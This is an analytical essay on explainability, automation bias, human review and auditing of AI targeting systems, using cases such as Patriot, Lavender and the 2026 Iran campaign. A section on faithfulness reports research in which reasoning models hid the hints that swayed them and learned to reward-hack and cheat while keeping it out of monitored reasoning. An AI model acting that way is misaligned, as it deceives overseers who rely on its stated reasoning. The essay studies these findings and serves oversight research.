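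A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output, such as "if the tube had been one-third shorter, the detector would not have flagged this vehicle". Software finds one by altering the image as little as possible until the detector's score drops below the threshold for flagging. Many different alterations may work, including specks of noise that nobody would notice, so designers have to limit the search to changes that mean something to people. Counterfactuals are probably more useful to testers, who can learn from them how an enemy might disguise a launcher, than to an analyst judging a single image.

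A confidence score can show which alerts need the most checking, though it gives no reason for them. Engineers compare the network's raw scores with the right answers on test images, then rescale the scores so that about nine in ten alerts marked 0.9 are correct. Launchers are rarer in open country, so a unit there would have to rescale the scores again using alerts it had checked itself.

A language model can write out the reasons for an alert: "The vehicle has a long tube, netting and fresh tyre tracks, consistent with a launcher." The analyst can check whether there are tracks, but she can't tell from the text whether they contributed to the alert, especially if a detector flagged the vehicle and a separate language model wrote the sentence.

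Most of these displays are static, as Zhang and colleagues note, but researchers are building more that let users compare cases or simulate changes. With one of these, an analyst could cover the netting herself and see how the score changes, which would teach her more about the detector than one fixed explanation.

### DARPA's explainable AI programme

Military research on explanations is older than today's AI models. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, the term "explainable AI" comes from work on a US Army system for training commanders. That system explained the task rather than how the AI worked.

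DARPA planned its own programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, as Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021), in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, recount in their retrospective. The aim, in the words of Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, was AI that end users could understand and "appropriately" trust. The teams tried three approaches:

- They built models with a structure that people can read.
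- They changed neural networks so that the networks learned features people can recognise.
- They fitted a simpler model to the inputs and outputs of an opaque one, which needs no access to the weights but explains only the imitation.

The programme's user studies involved 12,700 people. A researcher guided about 1,900 of them, and the rest worked alone. Turek, who helped write the retrospective, lists the main lessons. People preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough, and the mental effort of interpreting them could worsen it. They were more helpful when the AI was wrong, particularly in unusual cases.

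Of these findings, an analyst would most like the last to be true, but it conflicts with much of the later research. Turek's slides don't give the size of the effect or name the tasks that produced it, so it is hard to know how much weight to give the finding. The finding about preferences doesn't help settle the matter, because people may like an explanation that misleads them.

The slides give accuracy figures only for models, not for people. One technique compared the evidence behind a classifier's decision with the evidence it had used in training, and corrected some mistakes. It raised accuracy from 87.5 to 88.9 per cent in telling similar aircraft apart. Another tool helped people find hidden triggers that an attacker had planted in a classifier. Both results would matter more to the people who build and test a detector than to those who read its alerts.

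*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes how difficult it was to help users in an experiment with a modified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. Participants played alone, then with an AI helper, and then with the helper and explanations of its behaviour. The helper was good in some situations and bad in others, and participants could choose when to use it, so they had a strong incentive to learn the difference. This is a good test of understanding, although practice could account for some of any improvement in the last round. The team reports "a host of difficulties" in explaining very technical systems in non-technical terms.

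### Operators directing several unmanned vehicles

A separate line of military research studied what an AI agent should show to an operator it advises. In 2014 Jessie Chen of the US Army Research Laboratory and her colleagues proposed the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which has three levels. At the first level, the display shows the agent's plan, such as sending a particular drone to search the harbour. The second level adds the reasons for the plan, such as the drone's speed and camera. The third adds the predicted outcome and its uncertainty, such as an arrival in six minutes unless the wind changes. The levels follow an older theory of situation awareness, in which people first notice what is around them, then understand it, then predict what comes next.

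The best-known test is Mercado and colleagues' *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016). Participants acted as operators directing several kinds of unmanned vehicle. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered a second as a backup. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency, and the agent's recommendation was wrong in three of the eight missions at each level. Performance and trust rose with transparency, but workload and response time did not.

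This is among the more encouraging results for explanations. Someone who always accepted the top plan would have been right only five times in eight, so blind trust was a poor strategy. But the agent made mistakes because its calculations left out information such as the commander's intent or new intelligence, and an operator who saw its reasons could notice the omission. An analyst looking at the drainpipe may have no such additional information.

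A later review for Australia's defence science agency, *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), compared five studies, including Mercado's. Showing an agent's reasoning generally improved performance, but in two studies by Wright and colleagues, adding more information made it worse. Only one of the five studies measured whether operators understood the situation better. Their understanding improved when they saw the agent's reasoning and predictions, but not when the display also showed its uncertainty. Findings on trust were also inconsistent. Mercado's participants trusted the agent more only once they saw its uncertainty, while in another study, seeing the agent's reasoning raised trust.

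These mixed findings are awkward for a targeting display, because uncertainty is what a commander most needs to see. They suggest that designers should test different ways of showing uncertainty, and perhaps remove something less important to make room, rather than hide it.

By 2019 Army researchers were putting more weight on whether the machine worked, as the title of the Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019) indicates. Experiments of this kind also tend to use simulated agents whose reasons were written by the researchers and are correct by design, whereas a neural network's explanations may be wrong.

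### More acceptance, but not better judgement

To find out whether an explanation helps, researchers have to measure separately how often people follow correct advice and how often they reject wrong advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that counting how often people agree with an AI does not show how the advice affected them when they were already right or wrong. A display that doubled the number of accepted alerts could be excellent or dangerous, depending on how many of the additional alerts were correct.

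Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had people do three tasks with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Earlier studies had mostly used an AI that was more accurate than the people, who could therefore improve their results just by following its advice. People and the AI together did better than either alone, but explanations brought no further improvement. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

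A recent experiment produced a similar pattern, even though language models now write much more fluent explanations. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether used cars were reasonably priced or too expensive. Each person judged 16 cars with advice from GPT-5.1, which was right three times in four. Some participants also saw the model's written reasons, and some saw two further assessments, one based only on the car's photographs and the other only on its specifications.

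| Change to the display | Followed correct advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Adding written reasons | Rose from 69.9% to 74.6% | 40.0% before, 37.7% after (no clear change) |
| Showing the two separate assessments | Rose from 69.8% to 74.7% | Fell from 41.9% to 35.8% |

The written reasons improved overall accuracy by about three percentage points because people followed more of the advice, and most of it was correct. The results showed no sign that the reasons helped people tell good advice from bad. But only a quarter of the trials included wrong advice, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect on how often people rejected it.

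The separate assessments are similar to what a fused military display could offer, with one result from the drone's camera and another from radar. Participants took agreement between the two assessments as a sign that the advice was right, but did not change their behaviour when the two disagreed. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the advice was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. This was a little unfair to the participants, since agreement between independent sources is usually good evidence, but an analyst could make the same mistake with two outputs based on one video.

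Whether it helps analysts to accept more of the advice depends on how often the advice is right. If analysts reacted to separate assessments as the car buyers did, showing the assessments around the missile base, where 82 per cent of alerts are correct, would raise analysts' accuracy on alerts from about 65 to 68 per cent. In open country, where only 27 per cent are correct, showing them would lower accuracy from about 49 to 46 per cent. Real analysts would probably become more suspicious in open country, so these figures are only an illustration, but a display that passes a trial in one place can still lower accuracy in another.

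Even with both additions to the display, the car buyers were right only 67 per cent of the time. They would have been right 75 per cent of the time if they had always followed the advice. When they overrode the AI, they were more than twice as likely to introduce a mistake as to correct one. The same problem appears in other experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled more than 300 results from over 100 studies in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, a measure of how much results usually vary. The combination did better than the human alone when the human was the stronger of the two, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

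A follow-up in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.35 standard deviations.

The new analysis also links explanations to larger gains over people working alone. Explanations could produce these gains by helping people judge the advice, or just by making them accept more of it, which would help wherever the AI is stronger than the person. The authors call the comparison exploratory because the studies with explanations may differ from the others in many ways. Another limitation is that AI agents found and read the papers, and the authors checked only a sample of 30 at each stage.

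Adding a person or an explanation to a process does not prove that the process has become more accurate. This does not mean that a commander should accept every alert, especially in open country.

Much of the disagreement among these studies may depend on whether people could check what they saw. Mishra and colleagues cite research in which people's ability to independently verify a claim was a better predictor of reliance than the presence of an explanation. An analyst shown a heat map that highlights the drainpipe can zoom in and see that it has no launch rail, but she can't check a paragraph about the enemy's intentions this way. Differences in method also matter. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey of user studies that attributes their inconsistent results mainly to different ways of measuring success.

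### Would trained soldiers do better?

Most of this evidence comes from civilians, many of them paid a small fee to answer questions online. The used-car experiment excluded professional dealers and appraisers. The findings may not apply to intelligence analysts, who have training, colleagues and months of practice, and who know that people may die if they are wrong.

Some evidence suggests she would do better. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, online crowdworkers tended to gain less from AI than other participants did. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* describes a study of 70 people in which relevant information became useful only after several interactions with the system, so short experiments may underrate explanations. But Mishra and colleagues cite research on medical images in which more detailed AI output helped the least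 experienced people most, possibly because experts already see what the explanation points out.

*What is Human in Judgment?* reports the closest military comparison. The experiment tested 236 West Point cadets in 2025 and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from a 2022 survey. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing.

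The public changed their answers about equally often in both cases. The cadets changed theirs less often overall, but nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing. It made little difference to them whether the adviser was human. The paper concludes that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, and suggests that their education may be the reason.

The conclusion is plausible but goes a little further than the experiment supports. Cadets identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52 per cent for the public, so they had less reason to change their answers. The cadets were right to care about testing, but the "tested" label could not help them because the researchers assigned correct and incorrect recommendations at random, regardless of the label. The experiment also did not include explanations or officers with years of service.

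Trained staff probably also find an answer more convincing when it comes with an explanation, though nobody knows how much more. Armed forces could find out at little cost by giving half of a unit's analysts alerts with a heat map and the other half the alerts alone, using frames with known answers, and counting how many of the system's mistakes each group catches. The trial would need enough wrong alerts to measure how often analysts reject them, since earlier experiments have had the least data on this.

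### Is the stated reason the real one?

An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually caused the output. An unfaithful explanation can still be true of the world. For example, the lorry may have left fresh tracks even if the detector reacted only to the pipe. But an analyst who believes the detector used the tracks will trust it in the wrong cases later.

Visual explanations, like verbal ones, can misrepresent how a system reached its output. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested heat maps meant to show which parts of an image influenced a classifier. They replaced the classifiers' trained weights with random numbers and produced the maps again. With some popular methods, the maps hardly changed. Those maps mostly traced edges in the image, so they could not have shown what the network had learned. A buyer can ask a supplier to run the same test.

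In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested whether reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer, mention what influenced their answers. They gave the models multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one, such as a note that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the written steps mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. Claude's explanations were longer on average when they omitted the hint than when they mentioned it.

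The researchers also trained models in settings where a planted hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned a reward. The models learned to exploit the hint in almost every case. In five of the six settings, they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

An officer's leading question can also act as a hint, even when the system lists only the tube, the netting and the tracks as its reasons. If a neutral question gets a different answer, the system's first explanation left out something that affected its answer.

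OpenAI has reported more encouraging results from using written reasoning to monitor models. In March 2025 its researchers had one model read another's reasoning during programming tasks, and it caught much more cheating than a monitor that saw only the actions. But when they penalised the monitored model for writing about cheating, it learned to keep cheating without mentioning it. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that, across 24 test environments, the reasoning of most leading models was fairly easy to monitor, though monitoring was not perfect. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor.

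These findings are compatible with Anthropic's. When a model needs many written steps to solve a problem, it has to do some of its reasoning in the text, so a reader can learn a lot from it. Recognising a launcher in a photograph needs no written steps, and the model can add a plausible reason afterwards. Monitoring is also meant to detect signs of misconduct over many runs, while an officer wants to know the real basis of one recommendation.

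The officer may not see the model's original reasoning. OpenAI has shown users a summary instead of the full reasoning since it released its first reasoning model in 2024, and a summary can leave out doubts that the original contained. A force would also have to measure how faithfully each new model's written reasons reflect the way it reached its answer, or treat those reasons as unproven.

Written reasons can still be useful if the officer treats them as a list of claims to check. If the text cites a radar report from 03:40, she can look for the report and, if it exists, read it. This may show whether she should believe the model's answer, though not why the model gave it.

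### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research studies a network's weights and internal activity to find out what the network computes. In principle, it could show whether a model's stated reason for its advice was the real one.

In an experiment that Anthropic published in March 2025, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model, added 36 and 59. One path inside the model estimated the sum, while another worked out the last digit. The model answered correctly, but when the researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools, carrying the one, which did not match its actual computation.

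The researchers said their method gave a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, it captured only part of the computation. A person needed a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words, which is far too slow for an analyst who has ten seconds for each box.

Engineers can use such tools before a system reaches the field. If they discover that the detector responds to the sheds beside launchers, they can retrain it or warn analysts to be careful with its detections near farms. Analysts then benefit from interpretability research without seeing a diagram of the network. Engineers generally need white-box access to do this work.

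Simpler tools, such as probes, may be fast enough for live use. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity to detect one property, such as an input unlike anything in the training data. It adds little computing time and could switch on a warning light beside an alert. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that simple probes detected harmful requests better than a more elaborate technique that many researchers had favoured, and the team gave that technique a lower priority.

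A warning on the drainpipe alert would give the analyst a reason to ask for another image. But the probe will miss some unusual inputs and flag some ordinary ones. Testers would have to measure its error rates, and the analyst would have to learn them as well as the launcher detector's.

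## Does human approval show that a person understood?

An analyst who sees a warning light beside an alert may ask for another image, or may be busy and accept the alert anyway. The log can look the same in both cases, because a named person approved the target. The Pentagon relies on human approval when it defends its use of AI. Lyngaas reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee in 2026 that "humans make decisions" and that "AI is not making lethal decisions".

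On 16 September 2026, witnesses told the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US Congress, that human approval may not be enough. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," said Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, according to Military Times. She said that the person who makes the final decision may not have the information, time or ability to challenge the system's recommendation. Hegseth and Mysyshyn could both be right, because a human can give the final approval for every strike and still be unable to tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

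### What a real check requires

A person has checked a target nomination only if she could have discovered that it was wrong and stopped it. To do that, she needs enough time, some information that doesn't come from the system, the competence to interpret both that information and the system's output, and the authority to refuse without damaging her career.

The commission opened its hearing with a case in which a soldier had all of these. In Kirkuk, Iraq, in 2004, the squad leader Nick Ellison came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and ordered his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Ellison had a moment to look, saw the man's face himself, understood what he saw and commanded the squad. An officer at a headquarters can approve a strike while lacking any of these advantages.

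If she lacks time, she may see the box around the drainpipe but be unable to request a second image. Constant repetition can have the same effect as a deadline. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), an opinion piece, describes a medical machine that kept stopping with poorly explained error messages. Its operators got used to pressing a key to continue dozens or hundreds of times a day. When a real fault occurred, one of them restarted the machine several times and unknowingly gave a patient repeated overdoses.

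A person approving a system's output without independent information can only compare that output with itself, and may never learn what the system left out. An essay in War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes this from ordinary automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the software recommends. In what the essay calls the "triage trap", the software narrows the options before the commander knows there was a choice, so even a careful commander can't choose a target that the software left out.

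Even with an hour and three good sources, a commander who lacks competence may believe that nine in ten alerts from a detector with a 90 per cent detection rate are right. In the earlier open-country example, only 18 of that detector's 67 alerts were right.

Authority is harder to judge from outside, because an officer may have the formal right to refuse and good reasons not to use it. *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?*, published by the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, argues that commanders who trust their own judgement and turn out to be wrong may look negligent or reckless, while those who follow the AI can say they used the most advanced tool available. This is plausible, but there are exceptions. After one of the Patriot shootdowns described below, an Army board wanted to reprimand an officer for failing to stop the machine.

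Approval rates can reveal some of these problems. An analyst in open country who approves all 67 alerts has almost certainly accepted dozens of false ones. But a normal-looking rate proves little. An analyst who rejects 49 alerts at random has the same approval rate as one who rejects exactly the 49 false ones, but on average she approves only about five of the 18 launchers.

### The Patriot shootdowns

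During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. Patriot works much like an advisory system in semi-automatic mode, where the computer identifies and ranks threats and a person must approve each launch. In automatic mode, it fires unless a person intervenes. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) that in some of the 2003 incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a human confirmed an attack on a wrongly identified object.

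The Army asked John Hawley, a psychologist at its research laboratory, to find out why. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley traces the problem to the 1991 Gulf War, which left the Army overconfident in the automatic mode. The Army then staffed the system with less experienced crews and gave them less training. Training consisted largely of rote drills, and crews qualified by carrying out the procedures correctly, so they could pass without ever having to decide whether the computer had mistaken an aircraft for a missile. Kahn and colleagues note that official guidance in 2002 also made automatic engagement the default.

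The second shootdown happened even though commanders had kept the launchers on standby since the loss of the Tornado, so that someone would take a second look before the system could fire. Radar interference produced a track that looked like a ballistic missile, and the officer directing the batteries gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but the batteries below him were in automatic mode, so the first launcher that became ready fired. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor's own seeker found the F-18. The officer had in effect approved an attack without realising it, because he either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure.

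The investigating board recommended a reprimand because the officer had not aborted the attack after the launch. Hawley thought this was unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. He concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automated one.

Hawley had warned the Army about these dangers in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he had some stake in being proved right. But in 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also found a chain of human and machine failures. It criticised the displays, software and operating rules, so better training alone might not have saved the aircraft.

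An earlier disaster shows that distrust of the machine can be just as deadly. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. The Navy had taught its crews to put human judgement ahead of the ship's AEGIS combat system. According to Kahn and colleagues, AEGIS correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, reported a descending military aircraft. They had the right information on their displays and the authority to hold fire, but they misread the displays under stress.

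### What experiments have found

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military task. Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification test in which they could change their answers after seeing a recommendation. West Point cadets later took the same test. Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience.

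People with a little background in AI relied on it most. Their estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice peaked at 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for people with the lowest scores and 16 per cent for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. If the same holds in an armed force, a one-hour briefing on AI could make analysts more inclined to accept its advice.

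The pattern is suggestive, but it doesn't directly measure good judgement. As in the West Point study, the advice was right or wrong at random, so changing an answer could correct a mistake as easily as cause one. Rarely changing answers was therefore harmless in this experiment, but with a good detector it would leave more mistakes uncorrected. The figure for the highest scores is also based on only 25 participants, those who answered both AI knowledge questions correctly.

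Participants also changed their answers more often when the aircraft was harder to see, and less often if they had done well during practice. Seeking help with difficult images is reasonable, but people are also least able to tell whether the help is good on those images.

The West Point study did count mistakes. On the easier images, where a careful person could see the right answer, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the civilian comparison group in 9.0 per cent. These are percentages of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. For trials in which the AI was wrong, *What is Human in Judgment?* estimates that cadets switched about 8 per cent of the time and civilians about 18 per cent, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and AI background.

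Cadets seemed no better than civilians at accepting correct advice. The paper reports that cadets rejected it in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent. These figures probably exaggerate the problem, because the rejections seem to include trials in which a cadet was right from the start and kept her answer. The cadets' 516 trials are close to the total number of AI recommendations they would have received on the easier images (236 cadets saw five images each, with an AI adviser four times in nine, which makes about 524), and that total includes recommendations that matched the cadet's first answer.

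The study tested only whether people follow bad advice. It couldn't test whether they miss what the machine fails to flag, because every participant looked at every aircraft. An analyst who reviews only the frames where the machine has drawn boxes constantly runs that second risk, and experiments with soldiers have so far provided little evidence about it.

Another recent experiment found no automation bias. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign-policy research institute, reports that participants approved strikes less readily when a decision-support system supplied the information than when human intelligence officers did. The difference was greatest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers warn that this is a single study with clear limitations, but it is evidence against the assumption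 that people defer to any machine in any setting. However, someone can be wary of every computer-generated target and still be unable to tell which ones are wrong, so reluctance to approve strikes does not show that a person can find mistakes.

Results may also depend on how accurate the system usually is. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. A detector that is right 99 times in 100 gives its user little practice in catching errors. Experiments in which the advice is wrong half or a quarter of the time may therefore understate how much people come to rely on an accurate system over several months.

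### Lavender and the 20-second check

The best-known claim about rushed approval concerns Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call reported on a system called Lavender, citing interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and at one point had marked as many as 37,000 of them. According to the report, the army adopted Lavender's lists after checking a sample and finding that the system was right about 90 per cent of the time. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, and the report said officers used this time mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

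The Israeli military denied this account. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said analysts had to examine each target independently to make sure an attack would comply with international law.

*What is Human in Judgment?*, citing a later Washington Post investigation, says the claim that operators had only seconds was "likely incorrect". On this view, the way the army used Lavender reflected the level of confidence that its commanders had chosen to accept. That would be a different failure from analysts not having time to check a name, because a commander who accepts a low level of confidence has decided in advance to tolerate more mistakes.

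Israel has not published logs of the reviews, so outsiders have not been able to establish how long a typical review took, whether the 20 seconds was the whole review or one step in a longer process, or how often analysts rejected a name. The 90 per cent figure also comes from the officers' account, and it isn't clear what counted as a correct result.

If the officers' account is accurate, spending more time on this kind of check would not have helped much. If one name in ten was wrong, a list of 37,000 would include 3,700 people who did not belong on it. Most of them would probably be men, and would therefore pass a check of the target's sex. The officer needed evidence of what the person did, from a source other than the one that put him on the list.

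### A thousand targets in a day

The United States has given much larger numbers for its 2026 campaign against Iran. Kane and Chaudhry, citing the Washington Post, report that Central Command used AI to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They put the total at 13,000 strikes over 38 days, and cite a claim in the book *Project Maven* that the programme has since reached 5,000 targets in a day. Lyngaas reports that General Michael Kurilla, a former head of Central Command, said his staff had built a system that could attack more than 1,000 targets every 24 hours.

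One person reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break would have about 86 seconds for each. Ten people dividing the targets among them would have about 14 minutes for each.

| Pace | One reviewer | Ten reviewers | 100 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 342 a day (the campaign's average number of strikes) | 4 minutes | 42 minutes | 7 hours |
| 1,000 a day | 86 seconds | 14 minutes | 2 hours 24 minutes |
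| 5,000 a day | 17 seconds | 3 minutes | 29 minutes |

The actual number of reviewers is not public, so outsiders cannot tell which column is closest. Keeping ten reviewers at work around the clock would take 20 people on 12-hour shifts. The whole targeting cell in the 18th Airborne Corps exercises was that size, and its members also had other work to do.

The averages could also mislead in either direction. Analysts may have studied many of the targets for years before the war, in which case the AI was mainly arranging an existing list and the final review could be short. An air-defence radar in the desert also needs less attention than a launcher beside a warehouse with a night shift. But if a launcher has just appeared on a drone's video, there is no file on it to consult. Adding analysts may also not save enough time if one commander has to approve every target personally. With 1,000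 targets, the commander would again have 86 seconds for each, even working all 24 hours of the day.

At the September hearing, Mysyshyn said that AI had already cut decision times in Ukraine from hours to minutes. Military Times reports that Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment asked whether the Pentagon was collecting data to verify the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. Those data would be more informative than decision times. A force could show whether its reviews worked if it knew how many of its approved targets were wrong and how many wrong nominations its reviewers had stopped. The question has become more urgent since a US strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab, although nobody has publicly established whether AI contributed to that mistake.

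### Which remedies work?

Making a judgement before seeing the AI's advice is the remedy with the most direct experimental evidence, though that evidence comes from outside the military. Everyone in the aircraft experiments answered first, so those experiments can't show what difference it made. In 2022 Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested it on 19 veterinary radiologists who were reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer first took no longer, and they were less likely to agree with the AI. But this was true whether the AI was right or wrong, so answering first didn't make them better at telling when to trust it. They were also less likely to ask a colleague when they disagreed with the AI.

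Target nominations present a further problem because the analyst knows the AI's opinion as soon as a frame reaches her. A unit could hide that opinion by removing the boxes and mixing in frames that the detector did not flag. The analyst would then have to find the launchers herself, and she might catch some that the detector had missed. But if half the frames were unflagged, she would have twice as many to review, with seven minutes for each instead of 14.

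Training people on failures has mixed results. In 2000 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues tested people on a simulated flying task with an automated aid. Training that focused on automation bias made participants less likely to follow wrong instructions from the aid, but no less likely to miss problems it had not reported. After 2003, Patriot crews began to train on incidents like the shootdowns and learned how to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script. He blamed short courses and a personnel system that moved soldiers on before they became proficient.

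The West Point results are encouraging but don't prove that training works. Cadets were more likely than the civilians to be studying science or engineering, and they were much better at recognising the aircraft to begin with. The civilians also took the test three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot. At the hearing, Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, called for specialised AI training for people who work with targeting and intelligence systems. The Patriot experience suggests that such training should include unfamiliar failures and continue for as long as trainees do the job.

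A second reviewer helps only if she can catch mistakes the first one missed. If two reviewers each miss one wrong nomination in five, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in 25. But if the second sees the same screen with the first reviewer's approval on it, she may miss nearly everything the first one missed. Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews did no better than people working alone at noticing problems the aid had not reported or at resisting its wrong instructions. The Patriot commanders' second look failed because the officer in charge misunderstood what the launchers would do. A second reviewer is likely to help more if she doesn't know the first one's answer and works from another source, such as radar.

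Planting errors is promising but still needs testing. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes that organisations deliberately make an AI system give wrong answers to see whether people notice. In its hypothetical military example, the drill lasts long enough to test whether operators stay alert, and leaders respond to common mistakes by changing procedures, such as by adding a checklist. Airports already do something similar by adding fake weapons to X-ray images of real bags. Lyell and Coiera's finding gives some reason to expect that planted errors would keep people alert, since users would no longer experience the system as constantly accurate.

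The drills would measure analysts' behaviour even if they did not change it. An analyst who catches 15 of 20 planted errors might have a true catch rate anywhere from about 50% to 90%, so a unit would need perhaps 100 planted errors to get a useful figure for its analysts as a group. The unit would also have to ensure that no planted target could reach a weapon. That is easy on a training network but riskier in a live system, where the person who must remove the fake target may be as busy as the analyst.

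The logical case for limits on pace is strong, but there is little evidence for them. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), people estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images with AI advice. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), their average reliance rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under time pressure, while their confidence in their answers hardly changed. The effect is modest, and a laboratory deadline doesn't closely reproduce the pressure of facing a launcher that may be about to fire.

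A fixed limit could also lead to deaths if it delayed an attack on that launcher. A commander could instead limit how many nominations each reviewer handles in an hour and have urgent ones reviewed first, so that routine targets wait when the unit is short of people. Nobody has published the right hourly limit. A unit could find its own by giving its analysts the same mix of sound nominations and ones with planted errors at one a minute, one every five minutes and one every 15 minutes, then counting how many errors they catch at each speed.

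## What can be audited when the model cannot be explained?

A unit that plants errors can learn how many of them its own analysts catch. An outside inspector has only a model that nobody can fully explain and whatever records people kept, but can learn a lot from those records. In *Outlining Traceability* (2021), the computer scientist Joshua Kroll argues that traceability requires people to record how and why they created a system, as well as what it did, and to connect all of this to the goals it should serve. With such records, an inspector who can't follow a computation through the model's weights can still check which images engineers used to train the launcher detector, whether testers tried it on netting, who approved it and on what conditions, and whether analysts kept to those conditions.

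Kroll's *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018) claims that no system is wholly inscrutable. Whoever fields a system has judged it good enough for some purpose, so they should have reasons that others can examine. Kroll calls fielding inadequate technology malpractice. One of his examples is a lending model that has learned to favour well-dressed borrowers. Because dressing well doesn't make someone creditworthy, a reviewer can reject that model without tracing its calculations.

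Kroll also calls inscrutability a choice, which is too simple for a language model that a ministry licenses from a company. The ministry did not choose the training data and may never learn what they were. An auditor can still ask what evidence supported the ministry's decision to put the model into a targeting platform.

### Process, performance and single decisions

An audit can examine how people built and used a system, how often it is wrong, or what happened in one case. Evidence that answers one of these questions seldom answers another.

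| Audit | Question it answers | Main evidence | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Did people build, test, approve and use the system as the rules require? | Design files, test plans, approvals, training records | A detector that performs badly although everyone followed the rules |
| Performance | How often are the system and its users wrong, and in what conditions? | Test sets, and random samples of past cases with known answers | Why a particular case went wrong |
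| Single decision | What produced this nomination, and what did people do with it? | The record of that decision, and a rerun of the software | Whether the case is typical |

Suppose an analyst covering open country accepts the alert on the flatbed lorry with the drainpipe, and aircraft attack it. A process audit might find that reviewers had approved the detector only for daylight, and that the image was taken at four in the morning. A performance audit might find that 49 of every 67 alerts in the area are false, so mistakes like this are routine. An audit of the single decision might find that the analyst's screen never showed the detector's score. If everyone had followed the rules, a process audit alone would find no fault, even though nearly three-quarters of the detector's alerts in the area are false.

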